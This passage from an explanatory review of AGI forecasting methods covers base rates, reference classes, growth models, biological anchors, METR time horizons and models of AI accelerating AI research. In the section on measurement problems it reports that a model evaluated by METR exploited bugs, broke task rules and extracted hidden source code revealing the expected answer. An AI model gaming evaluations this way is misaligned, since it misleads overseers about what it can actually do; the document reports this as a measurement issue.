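Another objection is that AGI may need several breakthroughs, so the chance of success must have been lower in the first year than in the fiftieth. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete a series of steps. The yearly chance of AGI began near zero, rose and then slowly fell. After about 50 years, it was within a factor of two of the yearly chance in the simple model, provided that both models gave AGI the same chance of arriving in the first century. The results are close because the models assume no knowledge of how many steps remain, and there could be only one. Someone with good evidence that five more breakthroughs are needed should use a lower probability.

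Davidson combined the versions, giving 10 percent weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100. He said he chose the weights by intuition. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6 percent.

These numbers date from March 2021, before ChatGPT, and Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about what AI could do. Forecasters who use such evidence now expect AGI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026 the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fell in the 2030s, while some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years.

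### The reference class problem

A reference class is the group of cases used to calculate a base rate, and every case belongs to many such classes. A new café, for example, can be classed with other cafés, with small businesses, or with tenants at an address where the last three businesses failed. Each class may have a different survival rate, and the rates alone don't determine which one to use.

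This is the reference class problem, which philosophers usually treat as a difficulty for people who think probabilities are simply frequencies. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek argues that versions of it also affect the other main interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. A forecaster therefore cannot avoid the problem by calling a number a personal opinion, because the opinion still has to be based on some comparison.

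The estimated chance of AGI depends heavily on the choice of reference class. With 70 failures, mathematical conjectures imply a 4 percent chance over the next ten years, and transformative technologies imply less than 5 percent. Ambitious research goals imply between 0.3 percent (Davidson's lower limit) and 7.8 percent (his optimistic estimate), so even people who agree on the class can differ by a factor of more than twenty.

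Past jumps in economic growth are a more unusual reference class. Growth has sped up dramatically twice, after the spread of farming and after the Industrial Revolution. Two jumps in roughly 10,000 years suggest a 0.2 percent chance of another in any given decade. Counting from early humans, two million years ago, lowers the chance to 0.001 percent. But a larger economy has more people and resources for finding new ways to grow, so it may be better to measure the gap between jumps in doublings of the economy rather than in years. That method suggests another jump within about a century.

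More data would not necessarily help. The conjectures have the best data of Davidson's four classes, but he considered them the least informative because proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI. He considered the ambitious research goals the most informative because they share an obviously important feature with AGI, a well-funded field trying to achieve them. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* shows that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case such as the first arrival of superintelligence. The sensible response is to use several classes and report the resulting wide range, as Davidson did, instead of a precise number.

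### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson developed the comparison with earlier jumps in growth in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three periods of steady exponential growth described them well. In his preferred model, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over. Each new growth rate was more than a hundred times the previous one.

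If another jump of similar size occurred, the economy would double every one to three weeks. To estimate when this might happen, Hanson asked how much the economy had grown under each earlier mode before the next one replaced it. He estimated that the next jump would come in 1976, 1996, 2067 or 2075, depending on how he measured this growth. When he added the growth of animal brains as an even earlier mode, he got 2072 or 2120.

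Hanson also tested the model using only data up to 1900. It gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the transition to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method was less reliable for timing than for growth rates. Even the growth rate now looks doubtful, since world output took about 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, with no sign of approaching a six-year doubling time.

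The larger weakness is that Hanson's pattern comes from only two jumps between economic modes, too few to show how much the next one might differ. There may not even have been separate modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history could reflect one continuous acceleration.

### Growth that reaches infinity

David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, took the continuous view in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He studied estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period the economy tended to grow faster as it got larger.

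In ordinary exponential growth, output *Y* grows by a fixed percentage each year. If the percentage itself rises with output, the equation becomes:

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1 + *b*), with *a* and *b* greater than zero

Its solution is *Y* = [*ab*(*T* − *t*)]^(−1/*b*), which becomes infinite at the date *T*. When *b* is 1, each doubling of *Y* takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's schedule for computing speed.

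Economic theory offers a reason for this pattern. If an economy doubles its workers, factories and skills, its output should double. If its technology also becomes twice as good, output doubles again, because everyone can use a new idea at once without using it up. The economy then has four times the output, and so more to invest in the next round. In Roodman's illustration, output rises from 1 to 4 in one generation and from 4 to 36 in the next.

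Roodman added random shocks to the equation, to represent events such as the Black Death, and fitted it to the data. In the fitted model, with 2019 as the starting point, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side. The chance that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10^69.

Such a tiny number shows how misleading certainty within a model can be. The range covers random events and imprecise measurement, but it assumes that the equation is right, which Roodman's own checks give reason to doubt. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier.

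The 1960 population model that Thorstad cites used the same kind of curve, and its date has just passed. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates, and it predicted an infinite population around November 13, 2026. Gibbs (2026) says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The equation's projections were fairly accurate until about 1993, but then went wrong because people chose to have fewer children. World population has passed 8 billion, and many governments now worry about low birth rates.

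The feedback in Roodman's model has weakened. For most of history, more output supported more people, whose ideas raised output further, but in rich countries higher incomes no longer lead to larger families. AI could restore the feedback if companies could spend their profits on machines that do the work of people, including research. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth when capital can replace labour this well.

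This makes 2047 a poor forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. If growth can't keep accelerating without advanced AI, then extending the curve assumes that the AI will arrive in time. The date also comes from a projection of economic output, which could grow very fast without superintelligence or change little for some time after superintelligence arrived.

Critics also object to the equations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that explosive forecasts depend on a "knife edge". If the returns from accumulating more inputs are slightly too low, growth settles down, and if they are slightly higher, output goes to infinity. Roodman partly answers this objection by estimating the strength of the feedback from historical data instead of assuming it. But growth has been slow since 1990, so it is unclear whether returns in the present economy are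 high enough for explosive growth.

Roodman did not expect infinite output either. New inventions take time to spread, which is enough to prevent it. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up to the model, output shot upward and then collapsed. He took the infinity as a sign that the equation stops working at some point and that the economy's long-run path is unstable.

A modest argument remains against assuming that growth must continue at its recent pace. Growth has sped up greatly over history and nobody fully understands why, so people should give some probability to its speeding up again. Coefficient Giving calls this the ignorance perspective. It is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence for any particular date.

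### When specific evidence should take over

A base rate is useful as a starting point and as a check on overconfidence. Someone who starts with a 2.6 percent chance of AGI in the next ten years needs evidence about 37 times more probable if AGI is coming in that period than if it isn't to justify raising the chance to 50 percent. Someone who starts with Laplace's 12 percent needs evidence about seven times more probable. A chief executive's enthusiastic speech falls far short of either figure, because executives make such speeches whether or not AGI is near.

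The check also applies to very low estimates. Seventy years of failure to build AGI is not nearly enough reason to give it a one-in-a-million chance this decade. The exact percentages still deserve little trust. Davidson proposed testing his method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but he had not done so when he published his estimate.

He also described situations in which the method is of little use. Once Apple has announced the release date of the next iPhone, the history of past releases hardly matters. The method also adds little for projects that need years of visible preparation, such as building a large civilisation on Mars. And if people can measure how far they are from a goal and how fast they are approaching it, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip, they should use those measurements instead.

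Davidson asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had been in isolation since 1956, receiving only yearly figures on research effort and computing power and the news that AGI had not arrived. If that person came out today and spent an afternoon with the best AI systems, they would learn more about the next ten years than they had from 70 yearly reports of failure. They would then have little reason to keep treating 2026 as a year like 1957, though they might still disagree with other people about how much was left to do.

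## Extending measured trends to a threshold

Estimating when a measured trend will reach a goal takes three numbers: the current level, the rate of growth, and the level that counts as reaching the goal. A child who is 110 centimetres tall and grows 6 centimetres a year will reach the 122-centimetre minimum posted beside a fairground ride in about two years. Forecasters who extend trends in AI have data on computing power and on the tasks AI can complete, but they have to choose the threshold themselves.

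### Biological anchors

One of the most influential forecasts of this kind used the human brain to set the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated it in 2020 as a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra projected how much computation a developer could afford for training one system.

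Cotra started from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so a brain needs about 10^24 operations to learn what an adult knows. This "lifetime anchor" was the lowest threshold. The highest, about 10^41 operations, was an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems did during evolution.

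Most of the thresholds in between were estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network that does about as much computation per second as the brain. The estimates depended on how long the network must work before it gets feedback. If feedback comes after a second, the network can learn from many attempts with little computation, but if it comes after months, each attempt takes far more.

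Cotra gave each threshold a weight and estimated when cheaper chips, more efficient algorithms and larger budgets would let developers reach it. The combined median was close to 2050. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of threshold, because the highest is 10^17 times the lowest, or about 56 doublings. If the amount of computation developers could afford doubled every year, moving from the lowest threshold to the highest would delay the forecast by about 56 years.

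Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers work so differently that the resources one needs are a poor guide to what the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also argued that new algorithms could change the computation required by an unpredictable amount.

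Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that the method was meant to bound the date and could not pinpoint it. If enough computation would produce transformative AI by brute force, then the date when developers can afford that much is a rough upper limit, and better algorithms would only bring AI sooner. This defence is reasonable, but in making it Karnofsky concedes much of Yudkowsky's point. A new algorithm could bring AI decades before the limit, so the limit is little help to someone planning the next five years. The limit also holds only if developers have suitable data and training tasks as well as enough chips.

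GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 operations in training by outside estimates, roughly twenty times the lifetime anchor. It did not change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. Since then, forecasters have had less need to infer AI's abilities from its training compute, because they can give it tasks and see which ones it completes.

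### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a human expert needs. An AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would, so one with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

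METR begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 contains 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from seconds to more than a day. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. The professionals are new to each project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

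Next, an AI attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log2(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A more capable AI has a higher *α*, while *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50 percent chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is the time at which log2(*t*) equals *α*/*β*.

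Suppose an AI has a two-hour horizon and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. The curve then gives these chances:

| Time a human expert needs | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

Its 80 percent horizon is therefore only 30 minutes. An employer who needed 99 percent reliability could use it only for tasks no longer than a little over a minute.

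A 50 percent success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Asking an AI to retry a failed task therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success.

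Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

The estimated doubling time depends on which years the forecaster includes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR had suggested it might have been as short as four months in 2024. Each year has only a few leading models, so single-year estimates are uncertain.

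### From a horizon to a date

If a horizon *h* doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be *h* × 2^(*m*/*d*). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for *m* gives the forecast:

date = now + doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current horizon)

In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 14 times as long. Reaching that would take 3.8 doublings, or about 15 months if each doubling takes four months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 7.4 doublings, or about 30 months at the same rate.

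METR replaced these figures in November 2026, when it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier collection, as well as more open-ended ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Taking a working week as 40 hours gives the last two rows of this table:

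| Current horizon | Doubling time | Time until one work-month | Time until one work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (early 2026) | 4 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 12 hours (early 2026) | 7 months | 27 months | 52 months |
| 40 hours (November 2026) | 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 40 hours (November 2026) | 7 months | 14 months | 40 months |

With the faster doubling times, the trend reaches the work-year threshold in the summer of 2028 from either starting point. The two forecasts agree because progress between the measurements was close to the trend. This agreement supports the date only weakly, because METR changed the tasks between measurements and the comparison covers less than a year.

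The forecast is fairly insensitive to errors in the current horizon. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than twelve. With a four-month doubling time, a work-year horizon is 34 months away from the low end and 20 months away from the high end. An error in the doubling time matters more because it applies to every remaining doubling. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, changing the doubling time from four months to seven adds 22 months to the forecast.

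The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but notes that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Very small differences in the early data can imply very different ceilings, so a good fit so far does not show how long the growth will last. Growth could instead speed up if AI accelerates AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naively extending a compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

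### Saturated tests and uncertain hours

A test can locate an AI's 50 percent point only if it includes enough tasks that the AI fails. Cotra (2026), who had joined METR by then, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. The collection had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left few hard tasks that could distinguish it from an even better model.

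By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This is a common problem, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Forecasters therefore lose a reliable measure just as AI gets closer to the thresholds they care about.

Adding longer tasks extends the scale, but paying several experts to spend weeks on each one is slow and expensive. In the January collection, 29 percent of the tasks had no usable human timing, so METR relied on an expert's estimate. The share was much higher among long tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which had measured lengths. Human times in the November collection are also mostly estimates. A horizon of a working week therefore depends heavily on people's guesses about how long the tasks would take them.

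Errors in estimating how long tasks take people affect the measured time horizon more than its trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in these estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a 3.6-month doubling time, that would shift a forecast by about four months.

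ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and AI's abilities would seem to have grown more slowly than they did.

Cheating also complicates measurement. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model exploited a bug or broke a task's rules. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting that as a success would reward a skill the task was not meant to measure, but counting it as a failure might understate what the model could do without cheating.

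Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent a similar amount of progress. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by reanalysing results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it. Examiners use similar methods to estimate question difficulty and student ability at the same time.

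Nguyen and Fithian found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly changed as the time it takes a person rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, the relationship between time and difficulty was close to a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did.

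This does not undermine the overall trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. The method does not build in exponential growth, because it estimates horizons without using release dates. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their own estimates of underlying ability, suitably rescaled, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of rising ability, even though the hours on its axis are misleading in places.

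For a forecast, however, the hours matter. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the line may not stay straight for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the data. If a year-long task is barely harder for AI than a week-long one, AI could go from one to the other in a single release. If difficulty rises steeply, that could take much longer than 20 months. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale.

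### Choosing the threshold

A forecaster must also decide what horizon to use as the threshold. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo had estimated that this required an 80 percent horizon of three years. After seeing what Opus 4.6 could do, he reduced the requirement to one year. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

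The revision was reasonable, since experience with a new model can show that a requirement was too strict. But it was a judgement about which tasks are enough to replace an engineer, and that can't be derived from the trend line. The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. In the example above, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so requiring 80 percent adds two doublings, or about seven months at the latest pace.

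Cotra suggests that the threshold could be much lower than a year because long projects can be divided into shorter tasks. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, since each step depends on the result of the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and people almost always break year-long projects into smaller pieces. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some AI systems might manage others and divide a project of any size among them.

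Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. People on large projects benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. If so, the threshold would be closer to two months than to two weeks. Starting from 40 hours with a 3.6-month doubling time, AI would reach two work-weeks (80 hours) in under four months, two work-months in 11 months, and three work-years in 26 months. People who agree on every measurement could therefore give dates almost two years apart, depending on which of these thresholds they choose.

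No task length can serve as a threshold for superintelligence, because a superintelligence would also do things that no human could do in any amount of time. A 2,000-hour horizon means that AI has an even chance of completing a task that would take a human expert a year of work. To extend a forecast from that horizon to superintelligence, a forecaster needs a separate argument about how quickly AI would improve once it could do most research and programming.

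### From checkable tasks to open-ended work

A program can check the answers to METR's original tasks, and developers can most easily train AI on tasks of this kind. Training is harder when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

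Horizons vary widely between fields. METR (2026) reports that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A shorter horizon need not mean a long wait if it grows at the same rate. With a 3.6-month doubling time, AI would close a 40-fold gap in 19 months and a 100-fold gap in two years. The forecast becomes much less reliable if growth is also slower, or if human time is a poor guide to difficulty. OpenAI, for instance, found no correlation between the price of each job in a set of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and its models' success rate.

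The November update directly tested the transfer to open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only a few tasks, but they resemble parts of research that programming tests leave out, such as deciding what is worth measuring and recognising a bad argument.

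Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But nobody can calculate a doubling time from a change between two verbal grades. Getting from "borderline" to "useful" might take one more release, or several years.

Evidence also suggests that the horizons overstate what AI can do outside tests. METR scores its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or a need for outside context. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average score is 3.2 and that no task scores above 8. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

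In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between test results and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. The 80 percent horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. If these ratios stayed constant, real work would lag behind the tests by about a year and a half at the latest doubling time. Naam found that the gap was growing, which would make the delay longer and harder to predict.

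The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from another index of AI capability, and because some of the tasks that employees gave the models may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length are impossible, even a perfect AI would have no 80 percent horizon. The direction of the gap is easier to believe, since OpenAI itself reported that its models did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

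How much this delays automated research depends on whether judgement is a small part of the work or limits the pace of the rest. A company with AI that can write a month's worth of code in an afternoon still has to decide which experiment to run. If it takes six months to find out whether that decision was right, testing an AI's judgement also takes six months, and by then developers may have replaced the model being tested.

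## Models of AI speeding up AI research

Forecasts that extend a trend at a constant rate leave out the possibility that AI will take over the work of improving AI. If that happened, the amount of research would depend on how good the AI already was. Forecasters study this feedback loop with mathematical models.

### The feedback equation

Let *A* stand for the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let *R* stand for research effort. A standard model from the economics of growth then gives:

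growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent *λ* determines how much progress speeds up when effort increases. It is usually below 1 because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. The exponent *β* determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. For example, researchers can remove duplicated text from a training dataset only once.

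As long as people do the research, *R* grows through hiring. If *β* is 0.4 and the staff stays constant, progress slows to 76 percent of its previous rate each time the software doubles, so a company has to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), and progress accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. Here are two cases in which the first doubling takes six months:

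| | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.4 | *λ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 35 months | 10 years |
| Time for endless doublings | 46 months | No limit |

In the left-hand case, infinitely many doublings take a total of about 7.7 times as long as the first one. In the right-hand case, the software also keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly. The only difference between the cases is that the values of *λ* and *β* are swapped, and nobody can measure either value well.

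Real software progress would not follow the left-hand column to infinity. The thirtieth doubling would take about three days and the fiftieth about five hours, but developers have to train a new model before they can use many software improvements. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added this training step to the AI Futures Model, which made very fast explosions less likely. Efficiency also has a ceiling, because every task takes some computation and a fixed set of chips can do only a limited amount per second. The equation therefore describes a period of acceleration but contains no estimate of how far software could improve before reaching these limits.

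### Better researchers and more of them

In the simple equation, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

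Tadepalli's model separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on the tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining any more AI labour. A self-sustaining explosion on fixed hardware therefore requires both to improve fast enough.

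Efficiency improves "fast enough" if its return is above 1, meaning that doubling the total research done so far more than doubles efficiency. Each round of progress then makes possible more than enough research to produce the next. In the simple equation this return is *λ*/*β*, which is 1.5 in the left-hand case and 0.67 in the right-hand one. Capability has to meet a similar condition, based on how much research the company could do if the tasks still done by humans were the only limit.

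Tadepalli used recent data to estimate returns of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are above 1, but both intervals extend well below it. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations.

That figure is close to even odds because the inputs are so uncertain. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The capability estimate comes from METR's time horizons, so it has the same problems with long tasks. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which many sceptics consider the main obstacle.

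### Whether scarce computing power caps the effect

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and they need chips to do so. Better software cannot make more chips. If the number of chips stays the same, adding a few researchers may help because they can plan the experiments better, but adding many more will mostly lengthen the wait to run tests.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power. In one common model, which Kwa (2026) takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Ten times as much labour with the same computing power then makes research only about 3.5 times as fast.

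Adding this to the feedback equation can reverse its result. In the left-hand case, *λ* has to be multiplied by 0.55, which reduces it from 0.6 to 0.33. That is less than *β*, which is 0.4, so each doubling takes about 5 percent longer than the last and there is no explosion.

If labour and computing power are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, then computing power puts a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If they did, even a constant human staff could cause one.

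Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. The elasticity is above 1 if the two readily replace each other and below 1 if they are complements. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could examine how companies changed their mix of researchers and chips.

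Two reasonable models gave opposite answers. The one that counted raw computing power gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes an explosion plausible. The one that counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best AI models gave an elasticity of about zero, which makes an explosion very unlikely. Chips got cheaper, but the best AI models grew so fast that each full-sized experiment became more expensive.

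Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per company per year. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The answer depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Clever researchers can do a lot with few chips if a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts what will happen at full size, but much less if some algorithms show their value only at full size.

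### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model combines these mechanisms with a forecast of when AI will take over the research. AI Futures Project divides it into three stages:

1. AI learns to do all of a company's coding, which produces the Automated Coder.
2. AI acquires "research taste", meaning good judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).
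3. AI improves itself without human researchers, passing top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and then superintelligence, until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

The main inputs are human labour, computing power for running AI systems that do research, and computing power for experiments and training. The model allows the growth of these inputs to slow as companies run short of chips, money, energy or people to hire. The AI's own work feeds back into the pace of research throughout.

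Coding matters less with each stage, because faster programmers mostly produce more experiments that have to wait for chips. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can keep progress accelerating on the same hardware. As in the simple equation, whether it does depends on how fast taste improves compared with how fast good experiments become harder to find.

AI Futures Project states that only some of the model's values have a basis in data and that the rest are intuitive guesses:

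| Quantity | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time horizons of existing models | Measured in METR's tests |
| Revenue of AI companies | Financial estimates |
| How much AI speeds up programmers now | Surveys and experiments that disagree |
| Time horizon or speed-up needed for an Automated Coder | Judgement |
| Whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier | Judgement |
| How fast research taste improves | Mostly judgement |

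Research taste is especially hard to estimate because the model extrapolates it far beyond any human researcher, where nobody can check the result. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, the model's exponential rule gives an AI at nine standard deviations 3.7^3, or about 50 times the median.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues described a simpler way to estimate the date, starting from how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. These estimates put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

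If the gain doubles every 3.5 months, as adjusted survey data from Anthropic suggested, the date moves to November 2027. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough lower bound for the present speed-up, based on a METR study that probably underestimated it. Starting from 1.04 and doubling the gain every five months gives spring 2030. In the August update, three forecasters used the same model but gave different median dates for the Automated Coder: November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

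Kwa made a different criticism in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures Model had 33 parameters, and changing the one that sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative had eight parameters, left out time horizons and research taste, and assumed that people always do some of the work. Even so, its median date for AI doing 99 percent of AI research was in 2032.

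This agreement is some evidence that the broad conclusion does not depend on the complicated parts. The evidence is limited because Kwa took the parameter values partly from other forecasting models. Kwa also could not test the result against the past, because AI did little AI research before 2025.

### What went wrong in the AI 2027 model

The model behind *AI 2027* had attracted harsher criticism. In 40 to 45 percent of its simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four or five months, the horizon becomes infinite within about four years, almost regardless of its starting value.

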